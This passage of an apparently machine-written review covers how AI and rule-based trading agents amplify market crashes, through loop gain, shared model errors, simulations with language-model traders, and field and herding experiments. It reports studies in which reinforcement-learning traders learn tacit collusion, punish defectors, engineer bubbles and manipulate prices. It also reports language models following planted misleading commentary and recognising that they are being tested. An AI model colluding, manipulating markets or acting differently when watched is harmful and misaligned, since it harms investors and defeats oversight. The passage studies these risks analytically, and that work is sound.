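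The problem largely disappears if buyers know why the insurers are selling. In a numerical example that Leland cites, this knowledge reduces the price impact by almost 99%. A loop gain of 0.5 would become about 0.005, and a 1% shock would stay very close to 1%. As evidence, he notes that the Japanese government sold over $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT on one day in 1988, four times what the insurers had sold, with a negligible effect on the price. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the government had announced its sale beforehand, which also gave buyers time to find the money.

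### Traders who run out of funding

Even investors who recognise a forced sale may be unable to buy. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2008) models speculators who steady the market by buying from customers who need to sell quickly. The speculators borrow most of the money and pay the rest, called the margin, from their own capital. With a margin of 10%, $10 of capital supports $100 of shares. If lenders raise the margin to 12.5%, the same $10 supports only $80.

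A price fall can force these speculators to sell in two ways. In the loss spiral, they lose money on shares they already own, which forces them to sell and lowers the price further. In the margin spiral, lenders may take the price swing as a sign of greater risk and raise margins, which forces more sales and creates larger swings.

Each spiral adds to the loop gain, k, and together they deepen a fall by more than the sum of their separate effects. If each contributes 0.4, either one alone turns a 1% fall into a 1.67% fall. With both, k is 0.8 and the fall is 5%.

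The model also produces sudden collapses. In one example, a share is worth 120, the speculators have capital of 900, and customers want to sell 30 shares. The market can settle at a price of 120, with low margins, or at about 94, with higher margins. If the speculators lose 150 of their capital, they can no longer support a price of 120, and the market can settle only at a low price. At some level of capital between 900 and 750, a tiny further loss makes the price drop abruptly.

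Lenders who know what the share is worth have the opposite effect. They reduce margins when the price is too low, because the likely rebound protects them. This protection depends on the price rebounding soon, as it always does in the main model. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that it disappeared in an earlier version of the model, where the timing of the rebound was uncertain. They also find that margins on US stock-index futures rose in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007, which suggests that real lenders behave more like the uninformed ones.

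### Errors that do not cancel

Automated rules can also cause the initial shock if many of them make the same mistake. Suppose N agents each estimate a share's value and trade on the result. Each agent's error has variance s² (its average squared size), and any two agents' errors have correlation r.

The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of s², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

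(1 − r)s²/N + rs²

Only the first part shrinks as more agents join. If r is 0.5 and there are a thousand agents, the variance is 0.5005s². Two independent agents would give 0.5s², so the thousand agents count as about two. Ten agents with the same correlation already count as 1.8, so the other 990 add only about 0.2. If r were 0.1, a thousand agents would count as about ten.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call rs² a risk floor and point out that better models can raise it. Suppose an improved model cuts s² from 1 to 0.6 but raises r from 0.2 to 0.5. Every agent is more accurate, but the floor rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Ross, So and colleagues find that errors become more correlated as language models become more capable, but whether the floor rises also depends on how much the errors shrink.

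Using several suppliers helps less if their models resemble each other. In Kohli's formula, part of each agent's view is specific to its client, part comes from its supplier, and part is common to all suppliers. With Kohli's estimates, and one supplier serving about 80% of users, any number of agents counts as about two independent ones. Splitting the users evenly among a very large number of suppliers would raise that only to 3.5.

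Correlation is harmful here because the agents are wrong. If they all correctly see that a share is underpriced, buying together brings the price to its proper level sooner. Ross and colleagues therefore exclude trades that correct the price before they measure the correlation.

The floor and the loop gain can also combine. The average error of a thousand agents with r = 0.5 is typically about 22 times as large as that of a thousand independent agents. If their trades move the price and other funds respond by selling, the multiplier 1/(1 − k) applies to this larger initial move.

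### When a more accurate shared algorithm makes things worse

A shared algorithm can do harm even if nobody's trades affect a price. Kohli cites a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared algorithm can lower welfare even when it is more accurate for each user.

In a simple example of this, two lenders can each make one loan. Only one of many applicants would be profitable to fund, and loans to the others would break even. A shared score ranks the profitable applicant first 80% of the time and otherwise ranks them far down the list. Each lender could instead use its own analysts, who find the profitable applicant 60% of the time, independently of the other lender's analysts. The lenders choose in random order.

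If both lenders use the score, the good applicant gets a loan 80% of the time, because both lenders reject them whenever the score misses them. If both use analysts, the applicant is rejected by both only when both teams fail, which happens 16% of the time, so they get a loan 84% of the time.

Each lender still prefers the score. Switching from analysts to the score raises a lender's chance of making the good loan from 42% to 56% if its rival uses analysts, and from 36% to 40% if its rival uses the score. Both therefore choose the score, and each has a 40% chance, although each would have a 42% chance if both used analysts.

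Sharing the score would be better for everyone if it were right more than 84% of the time. If it were right less than 75% of the time, at least one lender would do better with its own analysts. Much of the harm from a shared mistake falls on the applicant both lenders reject, and neither lender has a reason to take that harm into account.

### A reason to sell first

A fixed-leverage fund sells after the price has fallen. A more sophisticated system might predict other funds' sales and try to sell before them. In a game-theoretic model by Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2025), AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. Kohli attributes the result to common data, speed and strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it.

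Suppose a shock has lowered a share's price by 1%. If other funds sell, the price will fall by another 4 percentage points. If they hold, it will recover the lost point. A fund that sells now avoids the 4-point loss in the first case and misses the 1-point gain in the second, so it should sell if it thinks the chance that the others will sell is more than one in five. Everyone holding and everyone selling are both stable outcomes, even though all the funds would be better off holding.

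Fast selling removes a fund's option to wait. If selling takes days, a fund can watch what the others do and lose little by following them, but if the others can finish selling in seconds, it has to act on a forecast. Funds with the same data and similar models may all reach the same forecast at once.

Using different models would prevent the run only if the forecasts differed enough. If each fund's sale raises the next fund's estimate above one in five, the run still happens but takes longer.

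The incentive to sell before others also depends on a shortage of buyers. Once the price is well below what the news justifies, an investor with cash can profit by buying, and further selling by others increases the potential profit. If enough investors bought, the run would stop. They may hold back because they fear bad news, as in Gennotte and Leland's model, or because they cannot borrow, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's.

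Whether speed makes a crisis deeper is less clear. The multiplier 1/(1 − k) doesn't depend on time, so the total fall is the same whether each round takes a week or a second, unless k changes. Slower selling lowers k if new buyers arrive in the meantime. In Kohli's theory, where 5% of the selling pressure fades each day, spreading a sale evenly over ten days reduces the largest price deviation by only about 20%. The difference could be greater when buyers are much slower than sellers. In the Foresight review, Leland writes that this happened in 1987, when insurers' programs sold faster than long-term investors could decide to buy.

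Faster systems could also help buyers and central banks respond. According to a May 2025 article on Danielsson's website, Models and Risk, AI speeds up crises but also gives the authorities new tools. Those tools are more likely to work in time if officials have decided in advance when to use them.

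## Simulated markets with learning and language-model traders

Researchers can use a simulated market to measure how much damage comes from traders sharing a mistake and how much comes from rules reacting to each other's sales, which theory alone can't determine. They can change the traders' opinions while keeping their risk rules fixed, or do the reverse. Several recent simulations use language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads information and takes actions such as trades.

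### Language models that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues measured how alike such agents are by giving seven language models 64 descriptions of a share. The descriptions varied recent price moves, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the share's price and its value. Each model responded to every description five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

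The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, with capability measured by two general tests unrelated to trading. Depending on the test, capability and a shared supplier together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, but the shared supplier had no significant effect. Averaging such models, however many, would remove at most about half of a single model's variance.

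The link with capability is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects six data points, and there are really only seven independent observations. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models even if their reasoning were similar. The two capability tests also rank some models differently. GPT-5.4-nano is third of the eight models in the paper's list on one test and seventh on the other. The remainders are not all mistakes, because a model that sells when analysts become pessimistic may be right to do so.

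Ross and colleagues then put three models, one at a time, into a market with a single share. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as language-model agents replaced random traders. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously.

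Beating random traders is easy here because every agent received a noisy reading of the true value. A simple rule that bought when the price was below the reading and sold when it was above would probably have done well too.

In a further test, every agent also received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to use a lower estimate. In a market made up only of agents, the average error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but with the misleading comments only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet.

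A trader who fully believed the comments would aim for a price 20–23% below the true value, so a large error follows almost directly from the instruction. The experiment shows that these models will follow unanimous commentary over their own reading of the value. But the evidence is more about shared information than about shared models, since the same comments might well have misled a mixture of models. Ross and colleagues ran this test three times per condition and the earlier one five times, which is enough to detect an effect this large but not to measure it precisely. They varied the proportion of agents but not the number of traders, so they did not test whether the error persists as the population grows.

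The restriction to a single stock matters most. An agent that dislikes that stock can only sell it, so any opinion the agents have in common moves the whole market. In a market with many stocks, the agent could buy a different one.

### Client agents with the same risk rules

Kohli simulates a few thousand agents that manage clients' savings in cash and the stocks of 20 large American companies. Each agent first forms a view, partly shared with other agents, of each stock's likely return. It then tilts the client's portfolio towards the stocks it favours, but only when the client has started a conversation, which clients do more often after a big market move. Next, it runs a daily risk check. Half the agents use volatility targeting, and 30% halve the client's holdings after a loss of more than 15% from the peak. The agent then trades immediately.

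The agents follow programmed rules and contain no language model. Kohli takes share returns from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022 and reshuffles them in blocks of about 20 days. Kohli bases the suppliers' market shares on usage data and the similarity between models on Ross and colleagues' results. The agents replace all their holdings about once a year, while American households replace 75% of theirs. Nobody knows how much of the market such agents will manage, so Kohli tries 1% to 15%. Kohli also assumes the proportions of clients under each risk rule, and these proportions affect the results considerably.

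Kohli's main measure is a tail loss, the five-day fall in the market that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. It is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Increasing the agents' share fifteenfold raises the loss about 3.5 times, roughly in line with the square-root law of price impact. Annual volatility barely changes, from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% at a 15% share, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the risk.

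These tail losses are rough estimates. A five-year run has about 1,260 trading days, so the worst 1% consists of about 13 overlapping five-day periods, which may come from just a few sell-offs. Another batch of runs, apparently with the same settings, gives a tail loss of 1.95% instead of 1.41% at a 5% share.

Kohli also simulates an older kind of automated adviser that has the same views as the always-on agents but reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The always-on agents cause tail losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older adviser does. At a 5% share the ratio is 1.82 ± 0.79, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to 2.6. The older adviser is slower, its reviews are more staggered, and they don't depend on clients' attention, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

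For the replays of past crises, Kohli uses the actual daily returns as the news and adds agents that manage 10% of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper (±0.6) |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 deeper (±0.8) |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower (±0.3) |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper (±0.4) |
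| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 deeper (±1.5) |
| 2020, COVID | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper (±1.1) |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower (±1.0) |

The agents do the most harm in a fast crash. In the long declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back as volatility subsided, before the market reached its lowest point. The figure for 2020 is probably too high, because the actual prices already include the effect of any selling by funds that had volatility targets then, and the replay adds the agents' selling on top.

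### Why shared models did not cause market-wide selling

Tail losses did not rise when Kohli made the agents' views more similar, from fully independent to all coming from a single supplier. Among agents that act strongly on their views, tail losses fell from 2.05% with independent views to 1.44% with one supplier. Kohli concludes that risk rules drive market-wide selling because they make many agents cut all their shares at once.

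Agents' views have little effect on the whole market in this model because an agent that comes to like one company mostly moves money into its shares from other shares. When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their views, extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 3.90% to 4.85%, while the tail loss for the market hardly changed.

This is as much an assumption as a finding, because each simulated client has a fixed long-run proportion in shares and the agents' ordinary views concern which shares to hold. A real language model might conclude that all shares are too expensive, and its clients would then sell together. Kohli simulated a similar error in a test of false information, making one supplier's agents pessimistic for five days. The market fell by at most 1.05% when that supplier served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. So a dominant supplier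 is dangerous when its error concerns the whole market. When every supplier had the same error, the market fell by more than 1.2% however evenly they shared the clients.

The square-root law also favours Kohli's conclusion, because under it forced selling lowers prices less when agents have similar views. Suppose agents with similar views have bought four units of share A and sold four units of share B, and risk rules then make them sell one unit of each. Their effect on A's price drops from 2 to 1.73, and their effect on B's goes from −2 to −2.24, so the average fall is about 0.25. If their views had differed and their earlier trades had cancelled out, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 1. With proportional impact, the average fall would be 1 in both cases.

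Kohli repeated the runs with proportional impact. The estimated benefit of moving from independent views to a single supplier shrank from about a 26% cut in tail losses to about 9%, which is within the margin of error. The claim that shared views make the market safer therefore depends on the square-root law. The weaker claim, that shared views do not make market-wide selling much worse, also holds with proportional impact but still depends on the assumption about rotation.

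Kohli builds a fragility index from the price impact, volatility and variability of the agents' combined trades, and divides it by 1 minus the estimated loop gain. He computed it for the first half of each of 240 simulated markets with random settings and used it to forecast tail losses in the second half. In the 80 markets he kept back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail losses. Removing the loop-gain term changed neither this figure nor the average error. The agents' share of the market explained 23% of the variation, and supplier concentration explained none.

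In this model, most of the damage seems to come from agents selling at the same time after the same outside shock, and little from the rounds of selling that follow. Even with proportional impact, risk rules for every agent and a 20% share of the market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would turn a 1% fall into a 1.06% fall.

That estimate may be too low, because Kohli infers the loop gain partly from how the agents' trades follow the direction of the previous day's return, while a volatility target responds to the size of a move regardless of direction. Cascades are also not always self-limiting. In one variant, Kohli let other investors withdraw during stress, so that a given sale moved prices up to three times as far as usual, and one of the three simulated markets collapsed.

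### Kohli's tested remedies

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated news and clients as the baseline, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of one dominant one | no change (±5%) |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% (±6) |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% (±10) |
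| Participation limit | −35% (±4) |
| Varied rule parameters | −52% (±6) |
| 5-day trades, participation limit and varied parameters together | −63% (±4) |

With varied parameters, agents use different volatility targets, memories of past prices and loss thresholds. The participation limit takes effect when the agents' combined trades reach 20% of a day's normal volume, and then caps them at 10%. The limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because they had already spread out the trades. A stricter limit cut tail losses by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

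The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varied parameters cut tail losses by 65%, while five-day trading cut them by 19%. Slower trading helps less here because the news raises the volatility reading, and all the agents respond to that reading. When every agent instead cut its holdings after a loss, five-day trading reduced tail losses by 34%, while varied parameters reduced them by only 8%, which is within the margin of error. Varied parameters make little difference under this rule because clients differ in how much they hold in shares, so they already reach the loss threshold at different times.

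The combination cut tail losses by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried, including proportional impact, at no measurable cost to clients. In the replay of 2020, it reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. But none of these tests includes traders who adapt. If hedge funds knew that agents spread their sales over five days, they could sell on the first day and buy back on the fifth. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could dampen the selling or trade ahead of it.

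### When one headline becomes a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how language models trade and fed those decisions into a simulated market, whereas the opinions of Kohli's agents are invented. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 descriptions of a 300-share position, three times each. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline about an investigation by the US securities regulator. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

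Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall but also sometimes sold losing positions.

The simulated market has one share worth $100, investors who buy whenever it is cheaper than that, and agents that each make a decision every four minutes. The headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a crash. When all the agents ran on DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs if there were 100 of them, 30% if there were 150 and 92% if there were 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever model the agents used.

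Much of this is due to how quickly the agents sell. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. When an outside seller sold that many shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. The agents sold theirs within about four minutes, faster than the other investors could buy, and the price fell by about 9.6%. The agents also overreacted to true news. When the share's value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value.

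Whether agents amplify a crash that starts elsewhere depends on the model. Without agents, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, while Luna agents made no difference. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Loop gain, which Kohli found unimportant, matters here because DeepSeek agents sell when prices fall and the agents trade within minutes in a thin market.

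Mixing the three models did not prevent the headline crash, which still happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents because all three models sell in response to the headline. In the outside crash, where the models disagree, mixing reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%. Using different suppliers helps only if their models respond differently to the event.

Varying the agents' timing raised the number needed to cause a crash. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. These results broadly agree with Kohli's on staged selling, except that here splitting sales fails when there are enough agents.

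Wang and Saxena also tested controls that work without input from the language model. Freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall reduced the average drop after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A limit that stops an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept agents from deepening the outside crash. A stop-loss, which instead sells at the same threshold, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares never started in 300 headline runs, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, which was also falling.

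The threshold of 200 to 300 agents applies only to a market this thin. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of the accounts with AI trading agents that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison is only suggestive, since those customers would all have to own the same share and receive the same headline within minutes. The simulated agents also could not look for a second source. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases when shown two famous hoaxes, a false tweet about explosions at the White House and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation.

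### Traders that learn to exploit others

Reinforcement learning can produce traders that plan to influence others, unlike the agents described so far, which only respond to prices and news. In its simplest form, Q-learning, a program keeps a table of the expected profit from each action in each situation. It tries actions, updates the table after each result, and gradually experiments less.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let several such programs trade on private information about an asset's value. Rivals who trade aggressively on the same information quickly move the price and leave each other little profit. The programs learned to trade more gently, as a cartel would, and earned more than competitive traders would, although they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

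*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the programs kept profits above the competitive level. When random trading in the market is light, a large price move reveals that someone has traded aggressively. The programs learn that the others respond to such a move by trading aggressively too, which would lower profits, so they hold back. When random trading is heavy, the cause is a learning flaw that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". An aggressive trade sometimes loses money by bad luck, and the program then stops trying it and never discovers that it was profitable on average. With a moderate amount of random trading, neither mechanism works well, and profits are closer to the competitive level.

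The second mechanism is an unusual form of correlated behaviour, in which the programs act alike because they share a flaw in how they learn. Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection is fair as a legal matter, but the harm to prices is the same whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

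The follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), lets the programs plan, meaning they anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. It also adds investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Dou explains why coordination should be hard in this market. Once a bubble has formed, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever failed to help. The programs overcame both problems. After good news they bought together, the trend followers pushed the price well above its true value, and the programs sold to them on the way down.

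Dou reports that this happens when trend-following is strong. Rules that sell after a fall and buy after a rise therefore amplify outside shocks and also give other traders a reason to create shocks. This resembles the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because the trend followers treat a rising price as a sign of value and the speculators move the price because the trend followers use it.

Two related studies suggest that the behaviour is not limited to one set-up. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines two programs that use deep learning, a more powerful method than a table, to sell large holdings of the same asset. It finds that when one program departs from the pattern they have learned, the other responds in a way that punishes it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) suggests that a program could learn to manipulate prices from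 a limited amount of market data, by finding profitable sequences of buying and selling that exploit its own effect on the price.

The earliest simulations of this kind were of shop prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts how Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that Q-learning programs competing to sell similar products learn to charge more than the competitive price, and keep prices high by punishing any program that undercuts the others. Sara Fish and co-authors later found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also reach high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affect how high those prices are.

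### What a simulation can establish

Goldstein argues that simulations with AI traders predict real behaviour better than experiments with people, because the programs "do not know the difference" between the laboratory and the market. This is plausible for Q-learning programs, which respond only to the payoffs they receive, but doubtful for language models, which may recognise that they are being tested. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the false tweet about the White House that hackers posted from a news agency's account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often mentioned the hack. When Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

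A program that behaves identically in a simulation and a real market may still face traders who behave differently. In Wang and Saxena's market, the stabilizing investors buy at a fixed rate, and Kohli's model represents everyone else with a formula for price impact. Real investors might learn to buy when agents sell, which would make crashes smaller, or to sell before the agents do, which would make crashes larger. Running the simulation more times reduces random error but can't show which would happen.

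Simulations are useful for ruling out general claims. For example, one simulated market in which three different models crash together would refute the claim that using several AI suppliers always protects a market, provided the simulation's assumptions are possible. Simulations are also better at comparing remedies than at predicting losses. Kohli's baseline differs by more than a third between batches, but because he tests each remedy on the same simulated news, the effect of the combined remedies has a margin of only 4 percentage points.

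In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will simulate portfolio managers dividing money between assets, and compare those that follow fixed rules with those that use language models under the same controlled conditions. This would fill a gap between Ross and colleagues' work, which has real language models but only one share, and Kohli's, which has many shares but no language models. The BIS also plans to study what makes the managers act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. It lists the project as ongoing and has not yet reported results.

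The sizes of these effects depend on quantities that can be measured only from market records, such as how many clients use each risk rule and how quickly other investors buy. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed studies of language-model trading agents and found none that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Kohli's index requires only the agents' combined trades, public prices and an estimate of price impact, so a supervisor who collected those trades could check its forecasts against real sell-offs.

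## Controlled experiments with people and AI agents

Simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to automated rules. An experimenter can measure those responses by assigning rules or information at random and watching what people or AI agents do. But the stakes in these experiments are small, and the settings are much simpler than a real market.

### Paying people for how they use their phones

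Many lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The three economists built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi took part. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid weekly cash rewards about the size of a typical digital loan, which was around $5. In some weeks the reward did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could record natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

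People responded most where responding was easy. Each extra cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors more than half their size, but the responses taken together are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some rewards also changed other behaviour. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

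Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate what it costs people to change each behaviour. In their model, changing a behaviour by *a* units costs *ca*²/2 cents, so someone paid *p* cents per unit changes it by *p*/*c* units. The estimate of *c* is about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls, so a reward of 1 cent per unit leads to about 29 extra texts or two extra calls. For average call length, *c* is over 3 million, so the same reward has practically no effect. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's theory, differences of this kind make an indicator less informative.

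In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers compared two kinds of rule, each with at most three inputs. The standard rule was a regression fitted to natural behaviour. The adjusted rule used the estimated costs to choose the weights that would work best once people gamed the rule, much as Hennessy and Goodhart propose.

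The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The adjusted rule added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

Some participants learned only which trait the app was designed to detect. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the root mean squared error across all traits, where the error is the difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual trait.

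| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. After disclosure, the adjusted rule's error was 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, so the adjustment removed 59% of that increase, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 22% to 96%. Disclosure raised the adjusted rule's own error by about 11%. While the formulas were secret, the adjustment did not measurably increase error.

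Keeping the formula secret protected the rules, at least for a while. People changed the relevant behaviours in the rewarded direction 75% of the time when they had the formula, but only 38.5% of the time when they didn't, which is less often than if they had guessed at random.

But people gamed the disclosed standard rule much less than the researchers' model predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The researchers had estimated the costs of gaming by rewarding one behaviour at a time, and people may find it harder to respond to three at once. A lender that relied on such a model could adjust its formula too much.

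Phone use was also a weak indicator to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would have been only about 1.5% less accurate than using the phone data. If the other traits were as hard to predict, the standard rule did worse after disclosure than a flat payment would have, and the adjusted rule probably did too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that allowing for manipulation limits the damage, but it gives little reason to think that a disclosed score based on phone use is worth having. It also did not involve repayment, and people had only a week to respond to each formula.

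Measuring manipulation costs by experiment is expensive, so a lender might prefer to ask people about them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare their experimental estimates with answers to hypothetical questions in the online appendix. The answers implied that outgoing calls are only 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, whereas the experiment put the ratio at about 14. The researchers' model predicts that using survey-based costs would still achieve about four-fifths of the improvement for the income rule, but none for the intelligence rule.

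### Traders who can follow the crowd

In Kenya, each person responded to a formula without seeing what anyone else did. Traders see each other's trades, so they can herd. In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment on herding with 32 financial professionals in London. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, repeated the experiment with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026).

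The market has one asset, worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, white for a high value or blue for a low one. Traders decide what they would do for each signal, and a computer then picks one of them to trade. After each trade, an automated market maker resets the price to the asset's expected value given the trades so far. Because the experimenters know every trader's information, they can tell herding from a response to the trader's own signal.

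In the first treatment, everyone knows that news has moved the value to 0 or 100. The price then reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, and each trader's best choice is always to follow their own signal.

In the second treatment, there is only a 15% chance of news, and without news the asset is worth 50. A trader who gets a signal knows that there is news and that the other traders are probably informed too. The market maker doesn't know this and assumes each trade has only a 14% chance of carrying information, so it moves the price too little. After several purchases, herding can be profitable because the asset can be worth buying even for a trader with a blue signal.

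Hansen and Lee ran the market of 32 simulated traders with each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results. All four were released in 2024 or early 2025.

| Decision | News certain: people | News certain: AI | News uncertain: people | News uncertain: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed whichever signal came | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
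| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Traded with the crowd whatever the signal (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal (contrarian) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal, with no clear crowd | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Did not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Did the opposite of each signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

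The original experiment did not report herding rates in a form that allows this comparison, so Hansen and Lee used simulation to estimate the human split between herding and contrarian trades.

The paper calls following one's own signal "rational", whichever signal it is, and this overstates how well the models did in the second treatment. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions there, but the models never herded. The professionals herded in about a tenth of the cases where it would have been more profitable for them. In one case, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, which would be correct only if it knew nothing about the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 on a white signal and 83 on a blue one. Both values were above the price,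 so the model should have bought on either signal.

The same mistake explains the contrarian trades in the first treatment. Once purchases have pushed the price above 70, a trader who ignores what those purchases reveal thinks the asset is overpriced whatever the signal, and sells. The models avoided herding largely because they overlooked what other people's trades revealed, so the result is little evidence of independent judgement.

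The averages also cover large differences between models. In the first treatment, Llama followed both signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so in under 40%, less often than the professionals. Small changes in presentation also affected decisions. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions went against both signals, including every decision by Claude 3.5. The colours did not affect Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, so newer models may not have this weakness.

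Instructions can also bring herding back. When the prompt stated that herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second treatment, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank that trained a model to make money might get similar behaviour, although, unlike the experimenters, it would not know when herding was profitable.

Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets using the choices they had measured. In the first treatment, prices reached the true value sooner with AI traders than with people. In the second, the median error fell fastest with agents that herd when told to, but their average error did not disappear because in a few markets the early signals were wrong and every trader followed them.

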